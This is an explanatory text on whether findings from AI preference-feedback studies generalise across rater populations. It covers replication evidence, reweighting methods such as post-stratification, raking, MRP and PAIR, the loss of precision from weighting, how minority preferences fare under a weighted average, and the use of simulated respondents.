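Schimmelpfennig, Spicer and colleagues (2024), in *Methodological concerns underlying a lack of evidence for cultural heterogeneity*, object that the project had little power to detect cultural differences. They note that 39% of the participants came from the US and that the samples elsewhere were drawn from universities and MTurk, where people tend to be well educated and used to computers. The comparison also split countries into just two groups, putting Chile with Germany and Sweden, and South Africa with China and India.

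When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues reanalysed the data with other measures of culture, the differences grew slightly but the conclusions stayed much the same. The data therefore contain no strong evidence of cultural differences, but they were poorly suited to detecting them.

When a finding about AI feedback fails in a new participant pool, it may never have been true of the original pool. A larger project suggests that this is often the first explanation to consider. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) reports attempts to repeat 274 positive claims from 164 papers. Nearly all the new studies were large enough to detect an effect of the size first reported, yet only 151 claims (55%) held up. That figure depends on how success is defined, and the paper's thirteen estimates range from 29% to 75%.

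### Survey experiments repeated on MTurk

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly show respondents different information or wording and compare their answers. Coppock took 12 such experiments on political attitudes, which other researchers had run on random samples of the public, and repeated them on MTurk. Across 40 effects, the original and MTurk estimates correlated at 0.85. Of the 25 effects that were significant in the original studies, 18 were also significant on MTurk, and no effect was significant in one direction in the original and the other direction on MTurk.

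Coppock's explanation is that most people responded to these treatments in much the same way. A statistical test detected varied responses in only one of the 40 original comparisons but in eight of the 40 MTurk comparisons, perhaps because the MTurk samples were mostly larger.

The direct comparison between samples is stronger evidence than this test, which compares the spread of answers with and without the treatment. Coppock's simulation suggested that the test would usually detect effects that varied between people with a standard deviation of 0.2. But Coppock assumed that the treatment would most affect the people with the highest scores beforehand, which widens the spread by 20%. If the effects were unrelated to earlier scores, the same variation would widen the spread by only 2%, and the test would probably miss it.

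Coppock also cites an earlier project by Krupnikov and Levine, who chose treatments they expected to affect some groups differently from others. Their estimates from MTurk and YouGov correlated at only 0.41. The high correlation in Coppock's study may therefore depend on the kind of treatment.

In *Generalizability of heterogeneous treatment effect estimates across samples*, Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018) compared how the same groups responded in two samples. They used 27 experiments that researchers had run on both a representative national sample and MTurk, and divided the participants by age, education, gender, race, ideology and party. For example, they compared the response of Republicans in the national sample with that of Republicans on MTurk.

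The two samples' responses differed significantly in 59 of 393 comparisons (15%). Chance alone would produce about 5%, so some of the differences are probably real. But the two samples never showed significant effects in opposite directions. In most experiments, every group's effect was close to the overall average, and the groups that seemed to respond most in one sample were usually not the ones that did in the other.

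The paper could have missed small differences between groups, because the groups were smaller than its headline figure of 101,745 survey responses implies. *Errata On Coppock, Leeper and Mullinix (2018)* explains that this figure includes people who took no part in the experiment in question and counts some surveys several times. The analyses used 69,599 observations, and the correction didn't change any of the estimates. Coppock and colleagues had already acknowledged that larger samples would reveal more differences, but argued that differences so hard to detect can't be very large.

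### Four experiments in seven democracies

All the participants in those 27 pairs lived in the US. In *The Generalizability of IR Experiments beyond the United States*, Bassan-Nygate, Renshon and colleagues (2024) repeated four well-known foreign policy experiments in Brazil, Germany, India, Israel, Japan, Nigeria and the US, with about 3,000 attentive participants in each country. In one, participants said whether they would support an attack on a country that either was or wasn't a democracy.

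Of the 28 results, 25 were significant in the expected direction and none was significant in the opposite direction. The clearest exception was India, where people were as willing to attack a democracy as a non-democracy. Indian participants expressed the weakest support for democratic norms, and across all seven countries, people with weaker support were less influenced by whether the target was a democracy. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues suspect that India's history of conflict with Pakistan also played a part.

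The size of the effects carried over less well than their direction. Averaged across the seven countries, two of the four effects were about half as large as in the original American studies, and another was about two-thirds as large. The original estimates could have been too high, so the drop may have little to do with the countries.

These experiments were favourable cases, chosen partly because they had produced robust results in the US and tested theories that should apply everywhere. The researchers also ran an experiment about a leader who either enters a conflict or stays out of it, on which they expected people to disagree. Entering the conflict improved people's opinion of the leader in three countries, worsened it in two and had no clear effect in the other two. The average effect was about zero.

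This happened because hawkish people rewarded the leader for entering the conflict and dovish people punished the leader for it, much like the example with effects of +10 and −10. Researchers in different countries could have reached opposite conclusions, and the average across countries hides how strongly people felt. Coppock's test detected varied responses in all seven countries for this experiment, compared with nine of the 28 results for the main experiments.

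Other evidence from outside rich countries is encouraging but limited to internet users. *How does progressivity impact tax morale?* describes a survey experiment with over 30,000 people in eight developing countries. The effects were almost identical whether or not the researcher weighted the participants to match the population by age and gender. But only 20–67% of people in these countries used the internet, and weighting the answers of those who did can't show how the others would have responded.

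### Different people or different designs

Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity in effect size estimates*, asked how much results change when researchers vary the population, the design of the study or the statistical analysis, and keep the other two the same. They used only projects whose design prevented selective publication of results. Their measure is the heterogeneity factor, *H*:

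*H* = √((*σ*² + *τ*²) / *σ*²)

Here *σ* is the standard error of a single study and *τ* is the standard deviation of the true effects across studies. If *H* is 1, the results vary no more than expected by chance. If *H* is 2, researchers should double a study's margin of error when generalising beyond the population, design or analysis they used.

| What varied | Number of estimates | Median *H* | Median *τ* |
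|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 70 | 1.08 | 0.06 |
| Design | 11 | 3.36 | 0.23 |
| Analysis | 5 | 4.08 | Not comparable |

*Competition and moral behavior* used 45 experiments with different designs to test whether competition affects moral behaviour. The researchers assigned participants to the experiments at random, so differences between populations can't explain why the results varied. A standard measure of the variation was 181, compared with about 44 expected from chance alone.

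The gap in *H* between populations and designs partly reflects sample size, because *H* rises as studies become more precise. If true effects have a standard deviation of 0.1, *H* is about 1.1 for studies with 120 participants each and about 1.6 for studies with 585. But *τ*, which doesn't depend on sample size in this way, was still nearly four times as large for designs as for populations.

Krefeld-Schwalb, Hua and Johnson (2025), in *Measuring population heterogeneity requires heterogeneous populations*, object that an estimate of how much populations differ depends on which populations researchers sample. Most of the populations behind the 1.08 estimate were university students in Western countries, who may be unusually alike. The three researchers calculated *H* from experiments that two of them had helped to run, mainly on online samples, and got values from 1.7 to 9.6.

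Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Reply to Krefeld-Schwalb et al*, accept, as in their first paper, that more varied populations might differ more, but they dispute these values. Some came from comparing only two samples, which is too few. For the ten online samples in the largest experiment, they calculated values from 1.0 to 3.2 across five effects. When they removed everyone who had failed an attention check, the range narrowed to 1.0 to 1.6.

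Removing participants lowers *H* automatically because it makes the samples smaller. The exclusions cut the data from 6,438 participants to 4,037, which alone would reduce an *H* of 3.2 to about 2.6. The rest of the drop suggests that the online samples differed largely in how many participants were paying attention. Three Prolific samples, including one from the US and one from the UK, gave very similar results, so the choice of platform may have mattered more than the choice between these two countries.

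*Evaluating mobile-based data collection for crowdsourcing behavioral research* also found differences between platforms when it tested the framing effect, in which people choose differently depending on whether researchers describe the same outcomes as lives saved or lives lost. The effect appeared in all five online samples, but its strength ranged from 0.21 to 0.51 on a scale from 0 to 1. At 0.51, about 75% of people would choose the safe option under one description and 25% under the other. At 0.21, the figures would be roughly 60% and 40%. Strict exclusions narrowed the range to between 0.28 and 0.52.

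Both sides of the dispute are partly right. Design mattered a great deal in the few projects that measured it, which fits the evidence that small changes to a feedback task can alter people's answers. But none of these projects compared populations as varied as the users of a global chatbot, so 1.08 is probably too low for those users. A developer who wants a result to hold widely should therefore vary the task as well as the raters.

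### InstructGPT's held-out labellers

The InstructGPT researchers checked their results on "held-out" labellers, who had produced none of the training data. These labellers preferred InstructGPT about as often as the original ones did. Reward models also predicted the choices of labellers left out of their training (69.6% accuracy) almost as well as those of labellers whose data they were trained on (72.4%).

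The models kept about seven-eighths of their advantage over guessing, which would be right 50% of the time, when applied to new people. Even 72.4% is close to the practical limit, because the contractors agreed with each other barely more often than that.

These tests address the risk that a model trained by about 40 people might learn their quirks. The held-out contractors hadn't taken the screening test either, so the preference for InstructGPT didn't depend on having passed it.

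Replications that recruit new contractors from the same vendors are weak tests of whether the results hold for the public. In the earlier example, a second sample from the same source would again be about 80% group A. With effects of +10 in group A and −10 in group B, it would again show a gain of six points, and the researchers would take this as confirmation even though the true effect in the target population is zero. The two samples would agree, however much the groups differed, because they contain the same mix of people.

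InstructGPT's 85% win rate over GPT-3 is more reassuring than the result's repetition in a second sample. If group A made up 80% of the pool, group B must have favoured InstructGPT in at least 25% of its judgements, because even unanimous support from group A would account for only 80 of the 85 percentage points. In a target population split equally between the groups, the win rate would then be at least 62.5%.

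A smaller advantage may not hold in the target population. InstructGPT's win rate against GPT-3 fell to 71% when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples. That advantage could in principle come entirely from group A, in which case InstructGPT's win rate in the target population would be only 44%.

| Win rate in a pool that is 80% group A | Lowest possible win rate in a target that is 50% group A |
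|---|---|
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 71% | 44% |
| 60% | 37.5% |

These are worst cases, and real groups rarely disagree so completely. But the calculation requires no assumption about how similar people are, and it shows why a lopsided result is safer to generalise than a narrow one. The pool must still include some members of every group, because if group B were missing, even a 100% win rate would leave its preferences unknown.

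### Which feedback findings should transfer

Feedback findings most resemble successful survey experiments when nearly everyone wants the same change. If one model follows instructions and another ignores them, a Brazilian teacher and an American programmer will probably prefer the same model, even if one person gives both models higher scores. Findings about methods that help people judge facts may also generalise, since debate improved accuracy by about seven points among both COVID-19 sceptics and people with mainstream views. The direction of these effects should usually carry over, but their size is less certain because, for example, people who already know the answer have less to gain from help.

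Judgements about values are more like the experiment on hawks and doves. Suppose a developer trains a chatbot to give religious advice more often, or to refuse more requests about drugs. Some people will like the change for the same reason that others dislike it. A pool with too few religious people could therefore get the direction of the effect wrong as well as its size. A result close to zero could mean either that nobody cares or that two groups care in opposite directions.

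Findings that a new model is far better than an old one generalise more easily than the order of the top five on a leaderboard. The leading chatbots are close in quality, so a modest difference in taste can change which one wins. HUMAINE's age groups ranked the same chatbots differently, even though its participants were mostly having ordinary conversations.

Feedback studies also risk selecting people for the preference they measure, a problem that these survey experiments largely avoided. Coppock accepted any US member of MTurk with a good record, regardless of how they would respond to his treatments. AI developers sometimes choose raters because they agree with the researchers about which responses are better, so the correlation in the general formula is unlikely to be near zero. If a company admits only raters who dislike long answers and then tests a method that shortens them, the result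 will overstate the method's appeal even if the raters match the public by age, gender and country.

Training a reward model is riskier than testing one contrast, because the model learns from thousands of comparisons. It may predict a new group's choices well on average because most comparisons concern clarity or factual accuracy, yet be wrong on the few that concern religion or politics. Researchers can't detect this from an overall accuracy such as InstructGPT's 69.6%, so they would need to report accuracy separately for the topics on which they expect people to disagree.

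Researchers can also choose new pools that differ as much as possible on whatever seems likely to change the effect. Bassan-Nygate and colleagues made sure their seven countries varied in military spending, in how long they had been democracies and in how many human rights treaties they had ratified. If an effect has the same sign at both ends of such a range, it probably has that sign in between.

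A developer testing a stricter refusal policy could recruit one group of people who worry a lot about AI safety, another of people who find chatbots too cautious, and a third of parents with young children. If all three groups prefer the new policy, that is better evidence that the public would prefer it than the same result in three more samples from the original vendor. If the groups disagree, the developer can report this limit in a constraints-on-generality statement, which tells readers whom the finding should apply to.

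## Reweighting raters to match a target population

Developers who can't recruit a representative pool can give some raters' judgements more weight than others. Pollsters do the same with survey answers, and HUMAINE used census shares to set its weights. Developers have to decide whom the result should represent before calculating the weights.

### Choosing the target population

A chatbot company could try to represent its users, the citizens of a country, the people its product affects, or experts on a subject. These groups may want different things. For example, users of a tool that writes sales messages may like persuasive ones, while the recipients may not.

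The three roles that Coyne distinguishes for raters (extending the designers' judgement, giving evidence and holding authority) each imply a different target.

| Raters' role | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgement | People who decide as the designers would | As error |
| Evidence about a fact | People who know the subject | Usually as error, settled by majority |
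| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample of the community | As information, kept as percentages |
| Authority over the system | A random, representative sample of the public | By whatever rule is fair, perhaps majority vote |

Coyne assigns tasks to these roles according to what would make an answer right. A company may decide whether its chatbot sounds excited or neutral, so raters can extend its judgement. Whether a medication dose is correct is a matter of fact, and whether it is offensive to repeat certain words from popular music depends on a community's standards. For political controversies, such as whether a chatbot should state who won the 2020 US election or decline to answer, Coyne wants raters to have the authority to decide. They would have that authority only if the company agreed to follow their decision.

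A pool that matches the population isn't always the best source of evidence. Coyne argues for a diverse pool when the question is what harm a response could do, because people often understand best how a decision would hurt them. A random sample of 100 people has a 37% chance of including nobody from a group that makes up 1% of the population (0.99¹⁰⁰), so a developer looking for harms should recruit members of such groups deliberately.

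Weighting raters to match a population is useful mainly when their ratings serve as evidence of a community's views. It is less suitable when raters have the authority to decide, since a weight of 3 gives one person three votes. Matching the census also can't restore views that a company removed by screening raters for agreement. Coyne warns that a company that describes such data as the public's judgement may appear to share responsibility for harmful outputs while keeping most of the control.

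### How one reward model averages two groups

Suppose 1,000 raters each compare responses X and Y once. Group A makes up 60% of the raters, and its members prefer X with probability 0.9. Group B makes up the other 40%, and its members prefer X with probability 0.2. The pooled preference for X is

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

If group A makes up only 30% of the target population, the preference there is

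0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.41

A reward model trained on the participant pool's ratings would score X about 0.49 points above Y, while one trained on the target population's ratings would score Y about 0.36 points above X.

Averaging raters' preferences becomes less intuitive with more than two responses. *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) proves that a Bradley-Terry reward model trained on mixed raters ranks responses by Borda count, which is a response's average probability of beating the alternatives. For example, if 60% of raters rank three responses X, Y, Z from best to worst, and 40% rank them Y, Z, X, the model ranks Y first because its average is 70%, compared with 60% for X, even though most raters prefer X.

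| Response | Preferred to X | Preferred to Y | Preferred to Z | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Y | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| Z | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The reward model ranks Y first, although X beats each of the others by 60% to 40%. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this as a known failure of Borda count. Y wins only because raters also compared it with Z, though some people might call it a sensible compromise because nobody ranks it last. Without Z, X would win, so the result depends on the set of responses as well as on the raters, and weighting the raters doesn't remove that dependence.

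### Putting weights into the loss

To correct the mix of groups, developers can give each comparison a weight:

weight = group's share of the target population / group's share of the pool

In the example with two responses, the weight is 0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5 for group A and 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75 for group B. The 600 comparisons from group A then count as 300, and the 400 from group B count as 700.

The developer then multiplies the usual training penalty for each comparison (−log P, where P is the model's probability for the rater's choice) by the rater's weight *w*:

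loss = −(*w*₁ log P₁ + *w*₂ log P₂ + … + *w*ₙ log Pₙ) / (*w*₁ + *w*₂ + … + *w*ₙ)

For a single pair of responses, the loss is lowest when the model's probability for X equals the weighted share of raters who chose X. That share is (300 × 0.9 + 700 × 0.2) / 1,000 = 0.41, the same as in the target population.

When some raters make more comparisons than others, the shares in the formula should be shares of comparisons rather than of raters. If group B supplies 40% of the raters but only 10% of the comparisons, a weight of 1.75 would leave it badly under-represented. Developers can avoid this by dividing each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons its rater made, so that every rater counts equally, and then applying the group weights.

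### The precision lost through weighting

Weighting makes a result less precise because it relies more heavily on fewer people. Sarig, Galili and Eilat (2023), in *balance*, describe a software package from Meta for weighting surveys, and use a standard formula from the statistician Leslie Kish:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

In the example, the effective sample size is 1,000² / (600 × 0.5² + 400 × 1.75²) = 1,000,000 / 1,375, or about 727. The developer paid for 1,000 comparisons but has the precision of about 727 from a pool with the right mix. The formula is approximate because it assumes weights are unrelated to answers. Here, opinion is more divided in group B, which gets the larger weight, so an exact calculation gives a lower figure of about 660.

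The loss grows quickly when a group is rare in the pool. In the next table, group B makes up half of the target population.

| Group B's share of the pool | Weight of each comparison from group B | Effective sample size from 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.25 | 960 |
| 20% | 2.5 | 640 |
| 10% | 5 | 360 |
| 5% | 10 | 190 |
| 1% | 50 | 40 |

For a team of 40 equally busy contractors, two of whom belong to group B, the same formula gives an effective number of about eight raters. Half of the result would depend on the preferences of two people. Developers can cap the largest weights to limit this, but the group then stays partly under-represented.

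### Post-stratification

The two-group calculation is the simplest case of post-stratification, which weights groups in a sample so that their shares match those in the target population. Gelman (2007), in *Struggles with Survey Weighting and Regression Modeling*, writes the general estimate as

estimate = (*N*₁*y*₁ + *N*₂*y*₂ + … + *N*ⱼ*y*ⱼ) / (*N*₁ + *N*₂ + … + *N*ⱼ)

The people in each group, or cell, share a combination of characteristics, such as being a woman under 35 with a degree. *N* is the number of people in the target population who belong to that cell, and *y* is the average answer of the raters who belong to it.

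Post-stratification works well when it uses only a few characteristics and each combination of them, or cell, has plenty of raters and a reliable population count. But each added characteristic multiplies the number of cells. Two sexes, two ethnic categories and four age ranges make 16 cells, and adding a three-category characteristic makes 48. With a team of 40 contractors, many of those cells would be empty.

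Developers also have to recalculate the weights for each new batch of raters. Gelman describes seven identically designed CBS polls from the same week in 1988. Across these polls, the weight for men ranged from 1.10 to 1.27 times the weight for women, depending on how many men happened to answer.

### Raking

Raking needs only the total for each characteristic, such as the share of people under 35 and the share with a degree. The developer adjusts the weights to match one total, then the next, and repeats the cycle until all of them match.

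In a hypothetical pool of 100 raters, 60 are young, 60 have degrees, and 40 are both young and have degrees. In the target population, 40% are young and 35% have degrees. To match the population's age split, the developer multiplies every young rater's weight by 40/60 and every older rater's by 60/40. Graduates then make up 56.7% of the weighted pool, so the developer multiplies their weights by 35/56.7 and everyone else's by 65/43.3. This moves the age split slightly away from the target, so the developer repeats both adjustments.

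| Raters | Number in the pool | After matching age | After matching education | Final weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Young, with degree | 40 | 26.7 | 16.5 | 17.8 |
| Young, no degree | 20 | 13.3 | 20.0 | 22.2 |
| Older, with degree | 20 | 30.0 | 18.5 | 17.2 |
| Older, no degree | 20 | 30.0 | 45.0 | 42.8 |

The raked sample matches both totals, but the share of each combination may still be wrong. In the real population, young graduates might make up 25% and older graduates 10%, which gives the same totals as the raked sample. If young graduates have distinctive tastes, the raked result will give those tastes too little weight. Sarig and colleagues therefore advise against relying on raking for conclusions about a subgroup. They recommend it when population figures exist for each characteristic but not for the combinations.

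To match a longer list of characteristics, researchers can use a regression to estimate how likely each kind of person is to be in the sample, then give more weight to the kinds who were unlikely to join. This avoids dividing people into a separate group for each combination of characteristics, but the weights depend on the regression being right.

### Multilevel regression with post-stratification

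Multilevel regression with post-stratification (MRP) estimates an answer for every cell, even a nearly empty one, by borrowing information from similar cells. The developer first fits a model such as

log-odds of preferring X = overall level + age effect + education effect + country effect

The model treats country effects, for example, as draws from a common distribution, so it pulls estimates based on few raters towards the average. The developer then puts the predicted answers into the post-stratification formula.

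For a simple average, the pull works as follows. If a cell has *n* raters, answers vary within cells with variance *v*, and cell averages vary around an overall average with variance *t*, then

cell estimate = (*n*/*v* × cell average + 1/*t* × overall average) / (*n*/*v* + 1/*t*)

Suppose 60% of people prefer X overall, the variance within cells (*v*) is 0.24 and the variance between cells (*t*) is 0.01. If four of five raters in a cell prefer X, the estimate for that cell is 63%, because five people are weak evidence that the cell differs from the overall average. If 400 of 500 prefer X, the estimate is 79%.

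Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) is most useful when there are many cells and some contain few raters. It still needs population counts for each cell, and its estimates depend on the model. *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification* (Giordano, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compares MRP with raking on a survey of 4,364 women recruited through Twitter. In the raw data, 46% had kept their surname when they married a man. After adjusting for age, education, state and decade of marriage to match the US population, MRP gave 29% and raking 26%.

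Raking and MRP each moved the result by at least 17 points, far more than the gap between their estimates. MRP was more precise, with a margin of error of about three points compared with four for raking, partly because raking gave some women weights above 30. But MRP left combinations of education and decade of marriage out of balance, while raking matched them even though they weren't among its targets. The survey alone can't show which estimate is closer to the truth.

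All these methods make uncertainty harder to calculate. In a simulation that Gelman reports, ignoring the weights gave a standard error of 1.2 points when the true one was 2.2. Weights also cause problems in regressions. When Gelman compared two surveys of New York City, weighted averages showed a rise of 3.4 points in the share of adults in good health, but a regression that controlled for the weighting characteristics gave a rise of 6.6 points. A reward model is more like a regression than a simple average, so weights that correct a poll may not correct a reward model equally well.

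### Copying labels from under-represented raters

Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, tested whether post-stratification can improve a trained model. Population-Aligned Instance Replication (PAIR) calculates the usual weights, multiplies them by a constant, rounds them and copies each label that many times. A label with a rounded weight of 2 appears twice in the training data.

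The researchers took 3,000 real English tweets that people had labelled for offensive language and hate speech, and used 12 labels per tweet to estimate how many people would object to it. They then simulated two types of rater, each making up half of the population. Type A was less likely than average to object to any tweet, and type B was more likely by the same amount, which the researchers varied from 5 to 30 percentage points.

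| Training data | Labels from type A per tweet | Labels from type B per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| Representative | 6 | 6 |
| Unbalanced, smaller | 6 | 3 |
| Unbalanced, larger | 9 | 3 |
| Adjusted with PAIR | 6 | 3, each used twice |

They trained RoBERTa, a small language model, five times on each version and tested it on 500 other tweets. They measured calibration as the average distance between the model's probability that a tweet was offensive and the share of people who had called it offensive. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which penalises both missed offensive tweets and false alarms.

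For offensive language, the unbalanced data made calibration worse, and this effect grew as the two types of rater differed more. PAIR restored calibration to about the level reached with the representative data. Accuracy barely differed between the four versions.

With six labels from type A and three from type B, the share of "offensive" labels falls by a third of the gap between each type and the average. At the largest gap of 30 points, the share falls by 10 points. A tweet that 70% of the population finds offensive would then be labelled "offensive" by about 60% of raters, so a model could still classify it correctly while underestimating how many people object. The classification would change only for tweets that about half the population finds offensive. Unbalanced raters therefore matter more to a developer who uses the probabilities than to one who uses only the classification. A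 developer might use the probabilities to send a post for review whenever 30% of people would object, for example.

PAIR did not help overall with hate speech, which accounted for only 16.7% of labels. The results were unstable, and over much of the range the unbalanced data gave better calibration than the representative data. Eckman and colleagues suggest that the rare labels and the simulation's design were responsible. The design may be the larger problem. If nobody had called a tweet hateful, type A's rate of "hateful" labels couldn't fall below 0%, but type B's could rise to 20%. The balanced data would then contain about 10% "hateful" labels for that tweet, although the correct figure by the researchers' measure was still zero. Data with fewer type B labels would be closer to that figure.

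On difficult tweets, where 40–60% of people had objected, this problem disappears. There, PAIR improved calibration for both offensive language and hate speech.

The experiment shows that copying labels can work when the developer knows exactly which characteristic divides the raters. It is much weaker evidence about real pools, where no two groups differ so neatly. The researchers also created only one random version of each data set, and the task was to classify tweets, not to compare chatbot responses. Because copying adds no new information, the 12 labels per tweet in the adjusted data are equivalent to about eight independent ones by Kish's formula, and a developer who counts the copies as new labels will overstate the precision.

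### What weighting takes for granted

Weighting assumes that the people in a group who join the pool answer like those who don't. In the example with responses X and Y, suppose only a tenth of group B would ever join a crowdwork platform. Those people prefer X with probability 0.2, but the other nine-tenths prefer it with probability 0.5. Group B's true average is then 0.47, and the target population's preference for X is about 60%. The weighted estimate of 41% is far too low, while the unweighted estimate of 62% is close only by chance.

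According to Sarig and colleagues, the magazine *Literary Digest* sent a poll to ten million people before the 1936 US presidential election, received about 2.4 million replies and predicted a decisive win for Alf Landon. Franklin Roosevelt won with about 62% of the vote. The magazine's lists left out many poorer voters, but research suggests that the larger error arose because people who strongly disliked Roosevelt were more likely to reply. Weighting the replies by income could have reduced the first error, but would have done little about the second if Roosevelt's opponents were more likely to reply at every income level.

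False answers about group membership also distort reweighted results. Suppose 2% of a pool belongs to a group and another 2% falsely claims to, perhaps to qualify for a study. Half of the answers weighted up to represent that group then come from people outside it. Screening may not solve this. The Pew Research Center found that matching people in online opt-in polls to a voter file, one way to remove bogus respondents, did not reduce error.

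Weighting also can't represent a group with no raters in the pool, because the weight formula would have to divide by the group's pool share, which is zero. Sarig and colleagues give the example of surveying only people in the United States to learn about North America, which no weighting could make representative of Canadians. A developer can still calculate how much the missing group could change the result. If 60% of raters prefer X but a fifth of the target population is missing from the pool, the true figure could be anywhere from 48% to 68%.

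Finally, the developer must know each group's share of the target population. A census counts people by age and sex, but not by how much they use chatbots or how worried they are about AI. When the shares are uncertain, the developer can check how far they would have to change to reverse the result. In the original example, Y stays ahead as long as group A makes up less than about 43% of the target population. The choice of Y is therefore safe if estimates of that share range from 25% to 35%, but not if they range from 30% to 50%.

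### Whether demographics are worth using

Age, gender and country explain little of the variation in individual judgements, but weighting by them can still work because it only has to correct group averages. People of the same age can disagree widely without biasing the result, as long as whatever divides them is unrelated to who joins the pool.

A more serious objection is that the correction may be too small to justify the loss of precision. Suppose two groups differ by 10 points, and group A makes up 60% of the pool but only 30% of the target population. The unweighted result is wrong by 3 points (0.3 × 10). Weighting removes this error but reduces the effective sample size by about 27%. With 1,000 independent comparisons, weighting reduces the typical total error from about 3.4 points to 1.9. With 100, the typical error is about 5.8 points with or without weighting. With fewer than 100,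 weighting would make the result worse on average.

Weighting by demographics is also inadequate when attitudes determine both who joins and how they answer. Eckman and colleagues recommend first researching what influences people's willingness to annotate and the labels they give, then collecting data on those characteristics from raters. This seems right, but the developer would also need a good survey of the same attitudes in the target population.

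### Minorities under a weighted average

Even perfect weights give the largest group the most influence. If group B were 10% of the target population, the overall preference for X would be 83%, and a reward model would favour X even though 80% of group B prefer Y. *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) notes that a reward model may treat a minority's preferences as noise.

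Increasing the minority's weight is a crude remedy. For Y to win, each member of group B would have to count as much as 12 members of group A. A developer could defend that weighting if the other response seriously harms group B, but hardly if group B finds it slightly too long. The comparisons alone don't show how strongly people feel, so the developer has to decide which case applies.

Coyne points out that people may reasonably accept majority rule if they lose some decisions and win others, but the case for it is weaker when a group repeatedly loses on the same kind of question. One alternative to majority rule, group-robust optimisation, gives priority to whichever groups the model currently serves worst. Another looks for Pareto-optimal models, meaning those that can't be improved for one group without becoming worse for another. There may be many such models, including one that gives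 a single group everything it wants, so the developer still has to choose among them.

### Representative samples on a small budget

In *When Representative Samples Produce Worse Outcomes*, Li, Namkoong and Scheinfeld (2026) argue that a representative sample can be the wrong choice for a small pilot study. In their mathematical model, a small trial tests a new treatment, a larger trial follows if the result is statistically significant, and the treatment reaches the target population if the larger trial also succeeds.

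A sample that matches the target population gives the best expected outcome if the pilot budget is large enough, but with a very small budget it is best to recruit from a single group. This is because the main risk in a small trial is missing a useful treatment when the result is too noisy. The choice of group depends on how large an effect the researchers expect there, how well that effect predicts the effect in the target population, and how much recruitment costs.

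Suppose a new chatbot wins 65% of comparisons in group A and 50% in group B, and the target population is split equally between the two groups. A pilot with 100 independent comparisons has about a 91% chance of a significant result in a one-sided test at the 5% level if all the comparisons come from group A, but about a 44% chance if they are split equally between the groups.

This is a good argument for testing early ideas on whoever is easiest to recruit, provided a broader study follows. It doesn't justify training a reward model on one group, because no later trial filters out mistakes before the model learns from them. The theory also assumes that a significance test alone decides what happens next. If the developer treats a small pilot as weak evidence and continues with promising ideas anyway, there is less reason to recruit only one group.

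### Juries and separate models

A developer can predict each rater's judgement and choose after training whose predictions to combine, rather than fixing the weights beforehand. Coyne describes this approach, called jury learning, as an example of giving raters authority. To judge whether a comment is toxic, for example, the developer might specify a jury of six women and six men, and the system would predict how such raters from the training data would vote.

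*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) proposes a version for chatbots. It trains several shared scoring functions and gives each rater a personal mix of them:

rater's score = *w*₁ × score 1 + *w*₂ × score 2 + … + *w*ₖ × score *k*

The weights *w* add up to 1. One rater's mix might be 80% the first function and 20% the second, and another's might be the reverse. A democratic process then filters the potential jurors, and the jury can change over time.

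A jury makes the choice of target visible and lets the developer change it without collecting new labels. Good recruitment is still necessary, because if the pool contains three older raters, a jury with six older members will mostly repeat or extrapolate from those three. The jurors' predicted votes must also be combined into one decision, so a majority can outvote a minority here too.

Training a separate reward model for each group avoids averaging across groups. In the earlier example, group A's model would favour X and group B's would favour Y. But group B's model would have only 400 comparisons to learn from instead of 1,000, and the developer would have to know or guess which group each user belongs to. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) replaces fixed groups with one model that infers a new person's preferences from a few of their choices. This approach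 makes more sense because people vary so much within demographic groups.

Personalisation suits matters that affect only the user, such as tone or length. It can't settle whether a chatbot should help with a request that might injure somebody else, because the potential victim doesn't choose the model. For these decisions, a developer still needs one policy and a way of combining people's views.

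### Simulated respondents

Language models can also imitate the missing raters. In silicon sampling, a researcher gives a model a person's characteristics and asks it to answer as that person would. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) credits the idea to Argyle and colleagues, whose early experiments reproduced overall patterns in US political surveys.

Digital twins are a more detailed version, each built from one person's interviews or earlier answers. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) cites a project in which twins of more than 2,000 people, built from their answers to over 500 questions, predicted 72% of their other answers correctly. This was 88% of the rate at which people reproduced their own answers when asked again. But a developer who has 500 answers from someone has already recruited them, so the result provides little evidence about people who are absent from the pool.

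The evidence on replacing human respondents with simulated ones is much less favourable. In the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Smith and colleagues (2026) found that digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. The report's chapter *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) adds that simulated respondents exaggerated differences between demographic groups and made some answers look almost universal.

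The pattern extends beyond the United States. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites a study of Singapore in which simulations were more accurate for young, male, Chinese and Christian people, and much less accurate for Malay respondents aged 35 to 44. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) cites evidence that models' responses cluster around the opinions of younger, liberal people in Western countries. Online pools often already contain many such people.

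Simulations can get the overall figure right while badly misrepresenting the groups. Suppose 55% of older people and 45% of younger people call a response unsafe. A model that relies on stereotypes might put the figures at 90% and 10%. If the groups are the same size, the overall figure is 50% in both cases, but the simulation has widened the gap between the groups from 10 percentage points to 80.

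In the Verasight report *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Morris, Leff and Enns describe a simulation that came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump but was off by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. A model may have seen many published polls on presidential approval, but it is unlikely to have seen any comparing two new chatbot responses. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits from the conclusion that simulations are less reliable on unfamiliar questions, although Pew's findings point the same way.

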